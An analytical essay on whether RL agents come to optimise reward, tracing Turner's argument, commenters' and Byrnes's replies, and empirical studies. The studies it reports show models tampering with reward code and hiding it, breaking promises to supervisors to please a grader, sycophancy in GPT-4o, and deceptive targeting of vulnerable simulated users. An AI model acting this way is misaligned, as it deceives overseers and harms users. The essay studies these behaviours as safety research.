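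Which ambitions emerge may depend on the order in which the agent learns things. One commenter sketched a story in which training moves the agent's goal closer to reward until the agent is smart enough to seek reward deliberately, as a means to whatever goal it has at that moment. Training then puts no more pressure on the goal to change, so it stays fixed. The commenter called even this story far too simple, because so much depends on what the agent learns first. Another participant doubted the strong form of this claim, arguing that whether a child loves its family doesn't depend much on the grade-school curriculum. The commenter replied that high school and college often do affect whether someone ends up working on existential risk or on homeless shelters, and asked for a single value that an AI would acquire whatever the order of its lessons, but the surviving exchange doesn't include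 one.

### Outcomes that nobody can rule out

One commenter quoted a long scenario of Yudkowsky's in which a series of mishaps in training an AI ends with a universe full of tiny molecules shaped roughly like paperclips. Turner called it very improbable. The commenter agreed, and said it was only an example of how little anyone could predict about the goals such an AI would end up with, not a forecast.

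Another commenter, who had often repeated stories like the paralysed face, said the point had always been that nobody knows how to rule them out, so something equally bad but harder to foresee might happen instead. The commenter argued that the field needs an argument that rules out such outcomes, at least with high probability and under stated assumptions, and that each story is a reminder that none exists.

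This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the smile button is safe, but Turner didn't think it was. He was objecting to people who seemed confident about which disaster would follow, and the defence doesn't justify their confidence. In 2022, nobody could rule out either the paralysed face or an agent that went on tidying the kitchen.

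## Whether the agent comes to want the reward itself

In most of the accounts so far, the agent forms its motives first and learns about the reward button later. One commenter thought this was the wrong order for a pretrained model. Even GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could predict that pressing the button earns more reward than doing what people want, so the agent need not discover this by trial and error.

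The commenter described how this knowledge could turn into behaviour. The agent observes its surroundings, and its text-predicting part assigns some probability to this being the "make humans smile" task, which it has read about. The agent then does what an AI in such a text would do and presses the button. Pressing it brings reward, and training reinforces whatever led to the press.

Turner replied that this was a fact in the agent's model of the world and not a motive. He knows about his own brain's reward centre, and he doesn't primarily care about it. That is true, but the commenter's story needs no motive at the start, only an attempt, and pretraining may make the agent try for the button more often. Suppose taking the button always pays 1, while the agent's other actions pay 0.6 on average because some jokes fall flat. If p is the probability of going for the button, its score rises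 on average by

α × p × (1 − p) × (1 − 0.6)

With p at 0.01, that is about 0.004α. If stories about AI have raised p to 0.2, it is 0.064α, sixteen times as fast.

In Turner's set-up, though, you are holding the button somewhere else, so an early attempt to grab it would fail and earn no reward. The argument applies better to a language model doing programming exercises, because the model may be able to open the script that scores its work.

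### Networks that learn from reward while they run

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that Turner's restriction to model-free methods leaves out the planning systems people worry about most, and that the essay's thesis fails even for the methods it covers. Model-free methods can produce a network that keeps learning from reward on its own after training has stopped.

In Gwern's example, an agent chooses between a good lever and a bad one. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and if you stop training and swap the levers, it keeps pulling left. A recurrent network is instead trained on levers that sometimes swap, with a record of its own rewards as input. If you stop training and swap the levers, it pulls the wrong one perhaps five times and then switches, even though all its parameters are frozen.

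It can be rational to wait for five misses before switching levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward three times in four and the bad one once in four, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the levers have just swapped. A miss is three times as likely if they have. Five misses therefore multiply the odds of 1 to 99 by 3^5 = 243, which makes a swap about 71% likely, compared with only 45% after four misses.

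So the training algorithm can lack any notion of reward while the network it produces tracks reward closely. But the example doesn't show that such a network would choose reward over a task, because in this game getting reward is the task. The example also depends on the network seeing its rewards, which Turner never said his agent could do.

Gwern and Turner also disagreed about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches through possible moves and uses a network to estimate how good each position is. Turner granted that a system that searches directly for reward is optimising reward, but he thought AlphaZero's learned estimates might track something else, such as captured pieces. Gwern answered that a long enough search reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the actual result, which corrects the estimates. Programs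 of this kind will give up territory when they are ahead, because a narrow win earns the same reward as a big one.

Gwern seems to be right about Go. But the smile agent has no rules for determining whether an imagined future ends with you pressing the button. It must rely on a learned estimate throughout, so a lot depends on what that estimate tracks.

### Seeing the button pressed

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes expects a model-based agent to want you to press the button, provided it can watch you do it, for instance on a video feed. Such an agent predicts the results of possible plans and chooses among them using a learned estimate of their value. The sight of the press comes just before every reward, so the learning algorithm attributes the reward to that sight.

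Suppose jokes lead to a button press six times in ten and clean floors three times in ten. If each press is worth 1, the agent's estimates for jokes and floors settle near 0.6 and 0.3, and its estimate for the sight of your hand on the button settles near 1. Byrnes doesn't think learning this takes millions of presses. After tasting a delicious restaurant meal just once, you can plan skilfully to go back, including finding the right bus.

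Turner distinguishes wanting the button press from wanting reward. When you are hungry, eating leads to reward in your brain, but you want to eat rather than to get the reward. He thinks the agent probably won't want reward itself, though he can't rule it out.

Byrnes also considers hiding the button. After the agent sends an email, people pause the agent, read the email and choose a score. They restart the agent, and the reward arrives with no visible sign beforehand. Sending a good email would simply feel satisfying, like swallowing food when you are hungry. Turner's webcam set-up is much closer to this version. Byrnes regards his argument as compatible with Turner's. Turner denies that an agent must come to want the button pressed, and Byrnes says that a careful set-up can make it want that.

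Hiding the button doesn't reassure him, though. People can only reward what looks good to them, so he expects the agent to value *seeming* to do the task, and to learn that getting caught is bad rather than that misbehaving is bad. The smile agent might similarly come to value a floor that looks clean from where the webcam is.

One reader pointed out that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so a clever agent might also want to lose its craving for the button. Byrnes answered that addicts have many other drives, which his recipe removes first. He added that an agent that keeps learning will find every substitute disappointing. His answer applies less well to the smile agent, which gets a bonus for exploring and may have spent a long time earning rewards for jokes and clean floors before it discovers the webcam.

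### Rewarding satisfaction as a serious proposal

Silver and Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in RL, seriously propose something like the smile button in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect the next generation of agents to learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data. A neural network would choose measurements of the world and combine them into a reward that suits the user's goal. If you ask to get fitter, for example, it might use your heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. You would also report how satisfied you are, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly.

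Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that an agent with the overall goal of supporting human well-being would notice people's distress if it started making too many paperclips, and would change course. He added that an enormous amount of research was still needed to make this safe.

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replied that the agent could score better by strapping your step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing you to exercise for ever. If signs of happiness count towards the reward, it could force or alter people to produce them, as in the example of the paralysed face. Byrnes also doesn't think the adjustable reward helps, because choosing between combinations of measurements can't avoid disaster if every available combination leads to it.

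These examples describe what would score well, but Turner's complaint was that an agent may not want what scores well. Byrnes acknowledges this, noting that people avoid addictive drugs because of their learned values, even though taking them would activate the brain's reward system. But he sees no reason to expect an agent's learned values to depart from a bad reward in just the way we would like. That seems fair, although it supports the general claim that something goes wrong better than it supports any particular item on his list.

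### Turner's reassessment

By 2025 language models often cheated on their tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his essay. In December 2025 he answered that they were confusing specification gaming with reward optimisation. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as hard-coding the answers to a test. In reward optimisation, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by rewriting the code that computes it. Turner thought nearly everything people had observed was specification gaming.

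Turner's line between gaming a specification and tampering with the reward can be hard to draw. One commenter recalled a model that was supposed to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer instead. Another answered that the timer is an input to the reward, like a camera, and not part of the reward mechanism. By that standard, your face is also an input, so the two standard answers to Turner's question fall on opposite sides of the line. An agent that paralysed your face into a smile would be gaming the specification, and one that seized the button would be tampering with the reward.

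Turner cited one experiment on tampering, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), which trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude on increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, from flattering a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The model was then given access to the code that computed its reward. Turner wrote that it changed that code in 8 of 33,000 trials. The paper reports 45 of 32,768, including 7 in which the model also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. On either count, it did not change the code more than 99.8% of the time, as Turner would expect. But a model that had not been trained on the opportunities to cheat never tampered in 100,000 trials, so the training did push behaviour in the direction his critics feared.

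Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking must take hold early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that early on the agent doesn't know about reward. Language models do know about it before RL starts, as the commenter had told him in 2022. He now thought reward optimisers likelier than he had then, for three reasons:

- Models read that smart AIs always chase reward, and may act out the stereotype once they think of themselves as smart AIs.
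- Giving a model a chosen priority had turned out to be much easier than he expected, and reward could be that priority. You might only have to tell it to.
- Since models already have the concept of reward, training can strengthen thoughts that aim at it.

He still predicted that ordinary RL would not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, and he set out what would prove him wrong. The system must meet his 2022 definition by choosing to get the reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and it must do so more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. This preference must come from standard RL training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it.

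### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Turner warned that a model's written reasoning can't settle whether it wants the reward itself. A model might write "To get higher reward, I should do X" as a loose way of talking about doing well, because it picked up the phrase in pretraining, or because it wants reward as a means to some other end. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, published a behavioural test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

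They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. None of the documents shows a model acting on these beliefs. The researchers then set both copies the same programming tasks and calculate

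gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − rate when users prefer them

The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both parties, positive for one that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows users. The second party is necessary because, in early trials with only one, a model that learned that party's preferences often inferred that everyone else shared them. Its behaviour therefore didn't reveal whom it was trying to please.

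The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, on average, across 14 kinds of coding task. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law, the gap between the two sides changed much less over training.

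A further experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish its work without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

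The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it learned from them that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained on programming tasks they could pass by editing the tests. This training raised the average gap on list comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than editing tests.

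These results suggest that a trained model does more than know about reward. Whether the late o3 checkpoint kept a promise depended on that knowledge. Højmark and colleagues review related evidence from Anthropic. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

Turner's prediction still stands. The 87% result doesn't count against it because the grader in that experiment rewarded finishing the task, so the model never had to choose between the task and the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary on OpenAI's blog, describes a case closer to his test. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint answered 4. That is a selected example, but across the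 researchers' tests of this kind, the two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases, well below Turner's 70% threshold.

The o3 run does better on Turner's requirement about training, since nobody told the model to maximise reward. It fails the last requirement, because doing what the model thinks the grader rewards is not interfering with the grader. Redwood's models come closer because they edit tests, but their training had rewarded editing tests.

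The study also doesn't separate a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means, perhaps to avoid modification, because both would act the same while a grader is watching. The method also has a bias towards the grader. A model that the researchers deliberately trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, which they attribute to weak training. This bias matters less for the o3 result because it compares stages of the same run, but that result comes from only one run.

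### Models trained on users' approval

Google's recommendation system in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* is closer to Turner's example of a person who smiles than a grader that runs tests is. Its designers wanted to reward it for satisfying people, but surveys cover only a tiny fraction of what people watch or read. A second model therefore predicts how satisfied they are with the rest, and much of the reward comes from those predictions.

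OpenAI accidentally ran something like Turner's experiment on the public. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. It praised bad ideas and endorsed users' doubts and angry impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had probably weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well on the company's standard tests and early users seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was off.

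This fits what some commenters expected, which was that the agent would value something that leads to the smile. Agreement and praise can lead to a thumbs-up much as a joke leads to a smile, and a chatbot can offer them without thinking about ratings. The episode is only weak evidence against the idea that an agent would want to press its own reward button, because the model had no obvious way to give itself a thumbs-up.

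Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced a worse version in the laboratory, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small language models on approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and travel booking, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. One told a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them, and behaved well with everyone else.

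This could be Turner's picture, in which different situations set off different behaviour, but it could just as easily be an agent whose single goal is winning approval and which has worked out whom it can fool. The method from the o3 study could help to tell them apart. Researchers could teach one copy of the model that these users have started to rate flattery lower, then see whether it stops flattering them.
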